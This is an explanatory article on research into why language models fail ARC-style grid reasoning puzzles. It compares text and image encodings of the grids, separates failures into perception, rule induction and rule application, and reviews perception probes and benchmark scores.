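# Concept understanding or unfamiliar format: why language models fail new grid-based reasoning tasks

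## What are grid tasks, and why does a wrong answer have several possible causes?

A grid task is a puzzle made of small grids of coloured cells. The solver sees a few pairs of input and output grids, works out the rule that turns each input into its output, and applies that rule to a new input. People see the grids as pictures, while language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually receive them as rows of digits. For years, the models solved far fewer of these puzzles than people did. But a wrong answer by itself is poor evidence that a model cannot reason abstractly. The model may have misread the input, found the rule but made a mistake writing out the answer, or rarely seen grids written in that format before.

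### The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus

Most research on grid tasks goes back to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now also known as ARC-AGI-1). The AI researcher François Chollet proposed it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as an intelligence test for both people and machines. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill from very little experience, rather than how well it performs after long practice at one game, so every task has its own rule. Chollet published 800 of the 1,000 tasks and kept the other 200 private so that nobody could prepare a program for them in advance.

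Tasks have 3.3 demonstrations on average and usually one test input. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, with a median height of 9 and a median width of 10. Each cell holds one of ten symbols, which people see as colours. The solver builds the output grid from scratch and has to decide its height and width as well as its contents.

An answer is correct only if every cell matches. A solver that gets each cell right with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, completes a 9 by 10 grid without a mistake only about 40% of the time. Chollet allowed three attempts at each test input, partly because some tasks are slightly ambiguous and partly because a test-taker may make mechanical errors when entering a grid. His design therefore accounted for solvers who know the rule but still get the answer wrong. Later evaluations allow fewer attempts. The ARC Prize, an annual competition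 on these benchmarks, gives a system two, while Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, counted only one for both models and people.

Solving a task requires no language or facts about the world. Chollet assumes only that a solver has what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge. The solver should be able to divide a grid into objects, and recognize that objects persist when partly hidden and affect one another on contact. It should be able to count, compare and add numbers up to about ten, and handle elementary geometry such as symmetry, rotation, and inside versus outside. Chollet also lists the ability to recognize that some changes serve a goal, though this may not be strictly necessary. Children typically acquire all this before the age of four, according to the competition's technical report,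 *ARC Prize 2024* (2024).

### Later benchmarks and current scores

ConceptARC, which Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues published in 2023, groups its tasks by concept. It has 480 deliberately easy tasks, 30 for each of 16 basic ideas such as "above and below" or "inside and outside". ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the original format, but each task requires several steps of reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people need about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task, compared with 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark replaces the demonstrations with small turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours, and the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting.

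Much of the research on why models fail at grid tasks used older models, whose scores don't show what AI can do today. A brute-force search program won the first ARC contest in 2020 with about 20%. The best score in the 2024 competition was 53.5%, and soon afterwards a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model reached 88% on another set of 100 tasks that its developers had not seen. People average 64% on the public evaluation tasks, which are somewhat easier, so Beger and colleagues treat ARC-AGI-1 as a test on which models have overtaken people.

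ARC-AGI-2 remained difficult for about a year and a half. The winning entry of 2025 scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the December 2026 results, Yi-Chia Chen's system reached 91.25% on the private tasks and four teams passed 85%. These programs ran offline on limited hardware. The system described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard with an open-source language model, four graphics processors and twelve hours of running time. On ARC-AGI-3, frontier models scored below 1% in March 2026, and by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

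### What a model receives

In a simple grid task, the input might be a five-by-five black grid with a red bar three cells tall in the second column and a single blue cell at the right-hand edge, level with the middle of the bar. In the output grid, the bar has moved right until it touches the blue cell, and nothing else has changed. Given another demonstration or two with the bar and the blue cell in other places, a person would probably see at a glance that the rule is to slide the red bar until it touches blue.

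Nearly all evaluations of ARC use one text encoding, in which each grid becomes a matrix of integers from 0 to 9. With 0 for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red, the demonstration looks like this:

```
Input            Output

0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0
0 2 0 0 0        0 0 0 2 0
0 2 0 0 1        0 0 0 2 1
0 2 0 0 0        0 0 0 2 0
0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0
```

Even this is kinder than what the model gets, because a reader of the page can still look down a column. To a language model, text is a single sequence of tokens, which are pieces such as a word, part of a word, a digit or a line break. The input grid arrives as one string, here with an arrow for each line break:

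```
00000↵02000↵02001↵02000↵00000
```

Suppose that every digit and every line break is one token. In a grid *w* cells wide, the cell in row *i* and column *j* has position (*i* − 1)(*w* + 1) + *j* in the sequence. Neighbours in a row are one position apart, and neighbours in a column are *w* + 1 positions apart. The three cells of the red bar are at positions 8, 14 and 20, with five other tokens between each and the next. The blue cell is at position 17, between two cells of the bar in the sequence, although it is three columns away from them in the picture. If the bar were horizontal and started from the same cell, it would occupy positions 8, 9 and 10. In a grid 30 cells wide, two cells that touch vertically are 31 positions apart.

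Some encodings put commas between the digits, which doubles the distance between neighboring cells in a row and nearly doubles it in a column. Others leave out separators, which can be worse because some tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) merge up to three digits into one token, so a single token covers several cells.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, checked whether this matters by rotating tasks 90 degrees, so that vertical objects became horizontal and vice versa. Rotation keeps the puzzle the same and changes only the text. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, did markedly worse when the objects were vertical. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the geometry is the same for any model that receives grids row by row. Such a model can still connect vertical neighbours, because its attention mechanism lets the processing of one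 token draw on any earlier one, so position 14 can connect to position 8 as well as to position 13. The difficulty is that the model has to work out how wide the rows are, and the width changes from grid to grid.

People also struggle with grids written as text. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) print one puzzle both as a picture and as nested lists of digits. They observe that the lists make it far harder for people to solve, though the rule is identical.

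### Three steps behind one score

A solver of the red-bar puzzle must get three things right. The first is perception, which means working out what the grids contain: their size, the colours and positions of the cells, and the fact that three red cells form one bar. Perception is needed whether the grids are given as text or as images. The second is rule induction, which means inferring the rule from the demonstrations. The third is rule application, which means applying the rule to the test grid and writing down the result without error.

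Each can fail separately, and any of these failures scores zero. A model might treat the red cells as three unrelated dots. It might read the grid correctly but infer the rule "move the bar two columns to the right", which fits the demonstration above but fails when the gap has a different width. Or it might correctly infer that the bar should slide until it touches blue, but then stop one column short or write a row with six digits.

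Wang and colleagues use a slightly finer division, with perception of the demonstrations and perception of the test input as separate steps. Because an early error usually spoils everything after it, they assign each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. The same reasoning gives a simple formula for the score *S*:

*S* = *p* × *r* × *a*

Here *p* is the probability that the solver perceives the grids correctly, *r* is the probability that it infers a rule that works, given correct perception, and *a* is the probability that it applies the rule without error, given that both earlier steps succeeded. Since each factor is conditional on the steps before it, the formula doesn't require the steps to be independent. It does leave out cases where the solver makes a mistake but still gets the right answer, such as when a misreading happens not to affect the result.

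Now take two models. One reads grids badly but reasons well, with *p* = 0.40, *r* = 0.90 and *a* = 0.90, which gives a score of 0.324. The other reads grids well and seldom finds the rule, with *p* = 0.95, *r* = 0.40 and *a* = 0.85, which gives 0.323. On 1,000 tasks their results would look like this on average:

| What happens | Weak perception | Weak rule induction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model misreads the grids | 600 | 50 |
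| It reads them but misses the rule | 40 | 570 |
| It finds the rule but writes a wrong output | 36 | 57 |
| It solves the task | 324 | 323 |

Both models score about 32%. Their expected difference on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC is less than half a task, so nobody could distinguish them by score. But they need quite different fixes. Perfect perception would raise the weak perceiver's score to 81% and the other model's only to 34%. Perfect rule induction would raise the weak perceiver's score only to 36% and the other model's to about 81%.

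Those projections assume that *r* and *a* would stay the same on the tasks that the model used to misread, which may well be false. Large, crowded grids are probably harder to read, and they may also have harder rules. If so, the weak perceiver would score below 81% even with perfect perception. An experimenter who improves one step and measures the score therefore learns something about where the failures come from, but can't calculate the other factors directly from the result.

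### Format familiarity

Format familiarity is how much exposure a model had to a given encoding and task layout in training, and it can change all three factors. A model trained on many integer matrices has had practice working out which digits are above one another, which raises *p*. If its training included thousands of ARC-like puzzles, it has also learned roughly what kinds of rules their designers favour, which raises *r*. Practice in writing rectangular arrays of digits makes a row of the wrong length less likely, which raises *a*.

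Small drops in reliability at each step multiply into a large drop in the score. Suppose a model has *p* = 0.95, *r* = 0.90 and *a* = 0.95 in the usual format, for a score of 81%. If an unfamiliar encoding cuts each factor by a tenth, the score falls to 59%. Someone who saw only the two scores might conclude that the model had never grasped the concepts, when in fact every step had become a little less reliable. They could also overestimate the model's understanding, because a high score in the usual format may come partly from practice with that format.

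At least one leading model has shown direct evidence of knowing the format. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained integers and mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those digits. The Foundation infers that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. It also describes how a developer could go further by having a model generate new puzzles, solve them, verify the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps for millions of puzzles. The Foundation believes something like this has happened with frontier models, intentionally or not. The colour names don't show how much exposure to the format affected the model's score.

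### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish between performance and competence. Performance is what a test-taker visibly does, such as the percentage of grids it gets right. Competence is the underlying ability the test is meant to measure. A pupil who has memorised last year's answers can perform well without the competence, and a fluent speaker of German can fail a listening exam because the recording crackles.

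Whether a failure counts against a model's competence depends on the purpose of the test. Chollet listed parsing grids into objects among the abilities that ARC takes for granted, and recommended comparing the intelligence of two systems only if they start from sufficiently similar prior knowledge. By that standard, a model that misses a vertical bar because the encoding scatters the bar's cells hasn't had a fair test of its reasoning. Recognising objects seems to be part of humanlike abstraction too, since the world doesn't come in labelled pieces either. But a person looking at the picture never has to reassemble the bar from positions 8, 14 and 20, so people and models still aren't being tested on the same task.

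High scores also need careful interpretation. *PotARCin* (2026) still uses ARC-AGI-1, though models have nearly saturated it, to examine whether a solver that produces the right grid has learned the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related problems. Beger and colleagues had models state their rules on ConceptARC and found that accuracy can overestimate competence when the grids are given as text and underestimate it when they are given as images.

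## How much does the way a grid is encoded change what a model solves?

The most direct way to test whether format matters is to give the same model the same puzzle in different encodings and compare the scores. Rows of digits, rows of colour names and a coloured picture can all represent the same grid, and a short program can convert any of them into the others without solving the puzzle. A solver that understood the concept and read every format equally well would score the same on all of them. A reliable difference therefore proves that the score depends on something besides understanding the concept.

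A change in score between encodings doesn't show which step of the task changed. If a model's score rises from 30% to 45% when colour names replace digits, the gain could come from perception, rule induction or rule application, or from a relative improvement of about 14% in each. Even when the scores are equal, the model may have solved different tasks under each encoding. Language models also often give different answers to the same prompt, so a gap of a few tasks on a small test may be noise.

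### From rows of text to lists of objects

Xu and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment on 50 of the simplest ARC tasks. They counted a task as simple if ARGA, a search program with only 15 functions, had already solved it. GPT-4 solved between 5 and 13 of the 50, depending on how the prompt was written. When the prompt included two similar puzzles with worked solutions, GPT-4 solved 9 tasks if the digits ran together, 12 if a vertical bar separated them, and 13 if colour names replaced the digits.

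Rotating the objects had a much larger effect. Of 50 tasks of a type called Fill, GPT-4 solved 46 when the objects were horizontal and 1 when they were vertical. These scores are consistent with two explanations. GPT-4 may have had a concept of filling that it couldn't apply to cells scattered through the text. Or it may only have been good at completing runs of characters, which gives the same result as filling when the objects are horizontal.

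The 1D-ARC task set removes the problem of columns by making every grid a single row and every object an unbroken run of text. GPT-4 solved 33 of 50 tasks in which a block moves by one cell, but only 12 of 50 in which it moves by three. Lost vertical structure can't explain that drop, because the grids have only one row. The one-dimensional tasks are also simpler than ordinary ARC tasks, so comparing results on the two sets can't separate the effect of encoding from the effect of difficulty.

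In a third experiment, ARGA first grouped the cells into objects, and GPT-4 received a list of the objects with their attributes. For the red-bar puzzle, such a list might contain one red object of three cells and one blue object of one cell. GPT-4's scores rose on every type of task:

| Tasks (50 of each type) | Rows of text | Object list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple ARC tasks | 13 | 23 |
| 1D: move by one cell | 33 | 50 |
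| 1D: move by three cells | 12 | 49 |
| 1D: move until contact | 11 | 37 |
| 1D: recolour by size | 14 | 40 |
| 1D: remove noise | 30 | 50 |
| Fill, horizontal | 46 | 48 |
| Fill, vertical | 1 | 49 |
| Pile, horizontal | 32 | 42 |
| Pile, vertical | 0 | 37 |

When GPT-4 received object lists instead of rows of text, the performance gap between horizontal and vertical objects nearly disappeared. This is good evidence that it had failed to recognize the vertical objects in the text. Xu and colleagues also found that its explanations showed correct reasoning for only 3 of the 13 correct answers from rows of text, compared with 20 of the 23 from object lists.

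But an object list may do part of the reasoning for the model. A program that produces one needs a rule for what counts as an object, such as whether two cells that touch only at a corner belong together, and finding that rule is often part of the puzzle. ARGA can group cells in several ways, and the researchers used whichever one ARGA rated best for solving each task, so the list carried a hint about the solution. The choice of tasks also helped, since ARGA had already solved all 50. On the full set of 400 training tasks, object lists raised the number of tasks GPT-4 solved from 81 to 97, a gain of only 4 percentage points, compared with 20 on the smaller set. The researchers attribute the results to ARGA and GPT-4 together.

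Adding information to the encoding doesn't always help. When the list also described how the objects related to one another, GPT-4's score on the simple ARC tasks fell from 23 to 16. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that relations did help in a recent system for ARC-AGI-3. On a perception test, a flat description of every cell scored 3 out of 28, while a version with guessed object roles and computed relations scored 25.

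### Pictures instead of text

GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, solved fewer of these puzzles from pictures than GPT-4 solved from text. Pictures might seem to allow a fairer comparison with people, who also solve the puzzles that way. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) made this comparison on the 48 easiest ConceptARC tasks, which had served as attention checks in an earlier study of people. People solved 95% of them and GPT-4 solved 69% from text. GPT-4V solved 25% from images, or 23% when the prompt included a solved example. Xu and colleagues got a similar result, with GPT-4V solving 2 of their 50 tasks.

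These scores are weak evidence of whether GPT-4V understood the concepts. It couldn't reliably convert a picture of a grid into text, so Mitchell and colleagues asked it to describe the output grid in words. They graded only that description, so GPT-4V could pass after stating the wrong rule or fail after stating the right one. The results also varied with the prompt. GPT-4V solved 12 tasks with one version and 11 with the other, but only seven with both, although the puzzles were the same. Beger and colleagues later compared text and images on ConceptARC with newer models, including o3, and also examined the rules the models stated.

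*How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning* (Wen, Wang and Bilal, 2025) suggests that text breaks up a grid's columns, while images can lose single cells. A vision-language model cuts an image into square patches of fixed size and processes each patch as a unit. If the patches are 16 pixels wide and the cells are 14, most patches cover parts of several cells, and a single coloured cell can blur into its neighbours. If the cells are much larger than the patches, the model has to assemble each cell from several patches.

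To test this, they took the first input grid from each of five ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe it, without asking for a rule. They used four text encodings and five image sizes, and later ran a sixth image size twice. The images also had coordinates such as "B2" printed inside the coloured cells. Another language model extracted the claims from each description, and the researchers scored them against the true grid:

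*score* = 100 − Σ *w* × |*G* △ *C*| / |*G*|

For each feature, such as a dot or a frame, *G* is the set of cells it occupies and *C* is the set the model claimed. △ gives the cells that belong to only one of the two sets, and *w* is a weight people assigned based on how much the feature matters for solving the puzzle. A model loses *w* points for omitting a one-cell dot but 2*w* for placing it one column too far to the right, because the true cell and the claimed cell both count as errors. Scores can therefore fall below zero.

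One of the five grids was a large mosaic that most encodings handled badly. The averages below, calculated from the published scores for each puzzle, show how much it matters:

| Encoding | All five puzzles | Without the mosaic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nested lists (JSON) | 86.0 | 100.0 |
| Labelled columns | 78.3 | 92.5 |
| Digits separated by spaces | 73.5 | 94.7 |
| Labelled rows | 70.6 | 87.0 |
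| Image, fitted to 768 pixels | 60.2 | 73.8 |
| Image, 15 pixels per cell | 55.8 | 57.2 |
| Image, 24 pixels per cell, second run | 55.3 | 57.8 |
| Image, 24 pixels per cell, first run | 51.4 | 72.5 |
| Image, 14 pixels per cell | 48.5 | 66.0 |
| Image, 17 pixels per cell | 46.3 | 91.1 |
| Image, 16 pixels per cell | 42.7 | 69.9 |

Nested lists rank first with or without the mosaic, and text generally does better than images. The order of the image sizes is much less certain, because differences between runs were about as large as the differences Wen and colleagues wanted to explain. Images with 17 pixels per cell rank second to last with the mosaic and are the best of the images without it. Wen and colleagues recommend about one and a half patches per cell, or 24 pixels for this model, but their two runs at that size scored −33 and 45 on the mosaic.

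The individual mistakes are better evidence for the hypothesis, because they changed with the format. The model put a dot in column Q instead of P when the rows were labelled, and put two dots one row too high when the columns were labelled. Each time it found the right labelled line but miscounted the position along it, so the direction of the error changed with the direction of the text. When given images, it sometimes described a single cell as a 2 by 2 square, as one would expect if an image patch blurs neighbouring cells together.

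The same paper separates instruction errors from execution errors by splitting the task into two stages. In the first, the model studies the demonstrations and writes instructions for the transformation. In the second, a new prompt gives it the instructions and an input grid, and it writes the output. If the instructions are right but the output is wrong, the error lies in execution. Wrong instructions are likely to lead to errors in every output that follows them.

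Wen and colleagues ran this on one of the five puzzles, in which coloured dots grow into spirals, and measured the share of correct cells. The median was between 0.47 and 0.54 for single text encodings, 0.42 for images, and 0.69 when the model received rows, columns, nested lists and an image together. An output with 69% of its cells correct still counts as a failure on ARC. Rows and columns together scored only 0.33, less than either alone. Because the stages were separate, the researchers could trace about half of those outputs to one badly hallucinated set of instructions. Each run used the same encoding in both stages, so the medians can't show which stage the extra encodings improved.

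### Finding the rule and applying it

Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, changed the encoding in one stage at a time. They first had a model state the rule after seeing the demonstrations either as text or as images, and then had it apply both rules to text grids. Any difference in the final score therefore came from the quality of the stated rule. Next they kept the rule from the image condition and changed only the form of the grids to which the model applied it. They tested three models on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, with one attempt per task. The scores are percentages:

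| Model | Rule from text, applied to text | Rule from images, applied to text | Rule from images, applied to images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 10.5 | 13.5 | 6.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.25 | 38.75 | 23.75 |
| o4-mini | 42.5 | 45.5 | 25.0 |

Using images to find the rules raised the score by about 3 points on average. Using images to apply the same rules lowered it by about 15 points according to the paper's text, or 14 according to its table, which lists a slightly lower score with text grids for Gemini. That loss is far too large to be noise. The 3-point gain is only 12 tasks out of 400, so it could be luck for any one model, but all three models gained.

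Images lowered o4-mini's overall score by 17.5 points (first column versus last), even though the model found slightly better rules from images. The loss in the second stage was much larger than this gain.

A solver can often recognise a rule such as "keep the large connected blocks" even if it misreads a few cells, because the pattern is still visible in the rest. When it writes the output, however, one wrong cell fails the task. Images therefore suit finding the rule better than writing the output, because they show shapes clearly but make single cells harder to read exactly. Text gives the exact value of every cell but separates cells that touch vertically, so it is better suited to writing the output.

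Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the encoding changed the rule GPT-4o inferred. From text, it inferred that the rule was to select the most frequent number. From images, it found the correct rule, which was to keep large connected blocks of colour. Digits in text are easier to count than to recognise as a block. But they also found that on large grids, models working from images confused adjacent cells.

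To apply a rule to an image, the model must also read the test grid from that image, so the second stage still combines perception with rule application. The experiment shows that images lower performance at some point after the model has the rule, but it doesn't show whether the model misread the test grid or read it correctly and made a mistake in changing it.

The best system found the rule from images, applied it to text, and then drew the result as an image to check whether it fitted the demonstrations. This raised o4-mini's score to 46.75% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 42.25%, from 42.25% and 35% with text-only prompts that didn't ask for a rule. Checking also helped more with images than with text. After three rounds of self-correction, GPT-4o's score rose from 8.25% to 8.75% with text and reached 12% with images.

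### Different encodings solve different tasks

Encoding still mattered for the stronger models of late 2025 and early 2026. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026, then the highest verified score. While developing it, Land compared nine text formats: digits separated by spaces, semicolons, commas or vertical bars, XML tags, Python lists, other symbols, lists of coordinates, and a separate map for each colour. Commas worked best, and a poor format reduced performance by roughly 10%. Coordinate lists and colour maps were among the worst, which Land attributes to models finding them difficult to write. If so, at least part of the loss came from producing the answer rather than reading the puzzle.

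This is a developer's report, not a controlled study. Land doesn't report separate scores for each format, compared the formats on earlier models than the final system used, and lists a proper test among the experiments still to do. Beger and colleagues provide more careful evidence that small changes matter. When they replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell substantially on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

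Land's system also attempted puzzles from text, from images and by writing programs. On the 130 test grids for which it ran every method, it found a correct answer from text but not images for 13, and from images but not text for 17. The totals for the two formats differ by only four grids, although the results differ on 30. In one puzzle about magnifying a small region, 7 of 10 attempts from images were correct, compared with 1 of 8 from text. The text and image attempts used somewhat different sets of models, so the encoding may not explain all of the difference.

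Land found that slightly distorted images worked better than exact renderings, and suspects that exact ones encouraged the models to read the grid cell by cell as numbers instead of looking for shapes. Nobody has tested that explanation, but it would fit the finding that images help with rules but are bad for details.

*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) found a similar pattern on 200 new grid tasks based on real-world ideas such as melting ice, shadows and pulleys. GPT-5.2 solved 38.3% from text and 37.3% with images, but the tasks it solved were partly different. It solved 48.3% in at least one condition, which means it solved about 11% only from text, 10% only with images and 27% both ways. Gemini 3 Pro did worse with images (18.7%) than from text (23.9%), as did Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Opus 4.5.

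Encoding doesn't account for all of that. The image condition also used a different prompt that asked the model to look for an analogy. The combined figure includes twice as many attempts as either condition alone, and some tasks would have changed from wrong to right in a second set of runs with the same encoding, a control that Chen and colleagues didn't report.

The paper also reports a second set of scores, which count outputs with small slips as correct when the rule was evidently right. On these scores, GPT-5.2 did better with images (42.1%) than with text (40.2%), reversing the original order. It produced more grids that were nearly correct when given images, which is expected if images mainly harm the last step, producing the output grid.

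### Models trained on the pictures

Perhaps images hurt rule application only because these models had little practice in turning coloured pictures into exact grids. In *When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization*, Lo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks with no rule to discover, such as swapping the rows and columns of a table of numbers, or computing the next step of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies according to its eight neighbours. They trained a language model on the tasks as text, and a version of the same model with a vision encoder on the tasks as images.

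In these tests, the image model applied rules much more accurately than the text model. The text model swapped rows and columns correctly for 92.7% of 12 by 12 tables but only 0.8% of 20 by 20 tables, while the image model was correct for 90.8% at the larger size. In the Game of Life, text accuracy fell from 86.5% on 4 by 4 grids to 46.6% on 8 by 8 grids, while image accuracy stayed above 99.7%.

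Lo and colleagues then drew the text as an image, with the numbers running on from line to line instead of lining up in columns. The model trained on these images did worse than the text model, so the advantage came from the two-dimensional layout. Training on the task may not be the only reason these results differ from those of Zhang and colleagues, because the images contained printed digits instead of ARC's coloured cells and the vision encoder had already been trained. Still, the results show that a model can apply a rule precisely from an image.

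Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, dropped language altogether. They trained a small image model, with 18 million parameters, using only ARC puzzles and automatically generated variations of them. For each new puzzle, the model trains briefly on the demonstrations and then predicts the colour of every cell in the output. It solved 54.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks with two attempts, and a combination of several such models solved 60.4%. On ARC-AGI-2 the figures were 8.3% and 11.1%. Comparing these results with those of language models would not isolate the effect of encoding, because the architecture, training data and method of answering also differ.

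Comparisons within the paper are more informative. Adding several features suited to images, such as two-dimensional positions and training on grids of different sizes, raised the score by 27.7 points in total. Li (2024) had earlier found, in *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*, that a standard image model couldn't learn the puzzles even from plentiful data until it had a better representation of positions and objects. But when Hu and colleagues replaced the two-dimensional positions in their finished model with positions in a single sequence, the score fell only from 54.5% to 51.0%. Apparently, a model trained on enough grids can learn most of the layout without being given two-dimensional positions.

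Their model's answers also depended on each grid's size and position on the canvas. With one view of each test grid and one attempt, it solved 35.9% of the tasks. When the same trained model saw each grid in 510 random views and gave its most frequent answer, it solved 49.8%. On the additional tasks it solved this way, it produced the correct output more often than any other, so a wrong answer from a single view didn't mean that it had failed to learn the rule.

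## How do researchers check whether a model read the grid correctly?

Comparing encodings shows that the format affects the score, but it usually doesn't show which step went wrong. To check perception directly, researchers ask the model what a grid contains before asking it for a rule. The model might have to copy the grid, count the red cells, or give the row and column of a marked cell. These tasks have no rule to find, so a wrong answer can't come from a failure of rule induction.

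### Copying grids and locating cells

One simple check uses a text grid in which an X marks one cell and underscores fill the rest. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, asked two small open models for the row and column of the X, using 200 random grids of each size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model and format | 3 by 3 | 4 by 4 | 5 by 5 | 7 by 7 |
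| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, text | 80.5 | 73.0 | 62.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, text | 70.0 | 63.5 | 58.0 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, image | 78.5 | 82.0 | 77.0 | 80.5 |

The text scores fall as the grid and its string of characters grow, while the image scores stay roughly level.

A model that misplaces a lone X in almost half of all 7 by 7 grids will probably have trouble with rules about positions, but failing to report a position doesn't always mean that a model can't use it. In the main experiment, the models received a series of grids and had to indicate whether the X was in the same place as in an earlier one. The vision-language model did better at this with text than with images, although it had reported positions more accurately from images. Two text grids with the X in the same place are identical strings, so the model could presumably recognise a match without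 identifying the coordinates.

Copying is a stricter test because every cell counts. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models an image of a three-colour grid and a key, such as 0 for white and 1 for red, and asked for the matrix of digits. In each pair of figures below, the first is the percentage of grids copied without a mistake, and the second is the percentage of cells copied correctly. Guessing would get about 33% of the cells right.

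| Grid | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 by 6 | 97.3 / 99.9 | 100 / 100 | 99.0 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 9 by 9 | 0 / 65.6 | 97.3 / 100 | 97.3 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 12 by 12 | 0 / 41.5 | 94.3 / 100 | 69.7 / 99.2 | 100 / 100 |
| 20 by 20 | 0 / 33.7 | 0 / 64.4 | 0 / 87.8 | 47.3 / 84.3 |
| 32 by 32 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 34.1 | 0 / 38.5 | 0 / 35.0 |

At 9 by 9, close to the median size of an ARC grid, three of the four models copied nearly every grid. But an ARC task contains seven or eight grids on average, counting the input and output of each demonstration. If a model has a 97.3% chance of reading each grid without error, independently of the others, it reads all of them correctly in only about 81% of tasks. ARC grids can also be as large as 30 by 30, where all four models would probably fail. Some of the sharp drop in accuracy at 32 by 32 may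 come from the test's limit of 2,048 tokens per reply, which leaves only two tokens for each cell.

How an image shows the cells also affects how well models read them. Levental (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, made two images of each of fifteen 15 by 15 grids, one with black and white squares and one with printed characters (# for black and a full stop for white). The measure was F1, which combines the share of black cells that a model found with the share of cells it called black that were black. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.4% with characters and 29.6% with squares. ChatGPT 5.2 scored 84.0% and 39.2%, and Gemini 3 Thinking 62.8% and 28.7%.

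Counting correct cells would have hidden the problem. With squares, the models got between 66% and 73% of the cells right, but about 73% of the cells were white, so an all-white grid would have scored as well as the best model. The models made different mistakes. Claude reported too few black cells. ChatGPT reported far too many on dense grids and sometimes wrote rows of 16 or 17 characters. Gemini filled the denser grids with repeated L-shapes that weren't in the picture.

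These scores are surprisingly low next to the near-perfect 12 by 12 copies from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The larger grids may explain part of the difference. Neighbouring black squares also merged into one region, and Levental sent the grids in batches of five through the companies' chat websites. Adding gridlines raised Claude's F1 only slightly, to 32.6%. Printing a 0 or 1 inside each square, which Levental tried on three of the grids, raised Claude to 79.6% and Gemini to 85.7%, but ChatGPT only to 51.1%. Levental suspects that the models locate cells largely by recognising characters, which ARC images normally lack. The figures are rough, since they come from one run per condition and a second Gemini run went worse.

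Other checks don't require the model to copy the whole grid. In *OddGridBench* (2026), a model has to give the row and column of the one object that differs from the rest. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 35.5% on small grids to 15.8% on large ones, though it may have missed some of the objects because it never noticed the difference. In *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025), accuracy on simple grid tasks hardly changed with size. GPT-5-mini scored 100% in three of the seven grid categories there, but it couldn't copy a single 9 by 9 grid in the test by Zhang, Li and colleagues, so passing one perception check is weak evidence that a model would pass another.

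### Information that gets lost after encoding

A failed copy can also mean that the model read the grid correctly but lost track of its position while writing. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this in two open models, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B. In such models, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers and passes them to the language model. The researchers froze the encoder and trained a small classifier on 8,000 grids to recover each cell's colour from those numbers.

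On 32 by 32 grids, the classifier recovered every cell for both models. When asked to write out the matrix, the complete Qwen model got only 35% of cells correct on 12 by 12 grids, which is close to guessing. The colours were therefore present in the encoder's output but were lost before the written answer. But a trained classifier may pick up information that the language model can't use, so the classifier's accuracy doesn't show that the model perceived the grid.

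The pattern of mistakes suggests that writing out the grid was part of the problem. Accuracy generally declined from left to right and from top to bottom, the order in which the models wrote the cells. Accuracy on moderately sized grids was higher with more colours. With ten colours instead of three, Qwen's accuracy on 6 by 6 grids rose from 69.6% to 82.2%, even though a correct guess was less likely. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that distinctive cells serve as landmarks, while long stretches of one colour make it easy to lose track. If they are right, the plain backgrounds of many ARC grids would make copying harder.

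### Describing each image on its own

Direct probes measure how well a model reads grids, but not how many more puzzles it would solve if it read them better. Wang and colleagues addressed that in December 2025 with a two-stage pipeline. In the first stage, a vision-language model describes each image in a puzzle in words, without seeing the others. The prompt is the same for every puzzle in a benchmark and asks for things that people notice at once, such as objects, colours and shapes. In the second stage, a model receives the whole puzzle with the descriptions attached to the images, infers the rule and gives the answer. The one-stage version, used for comparison, gives a model only the images and asks for the answer directly.

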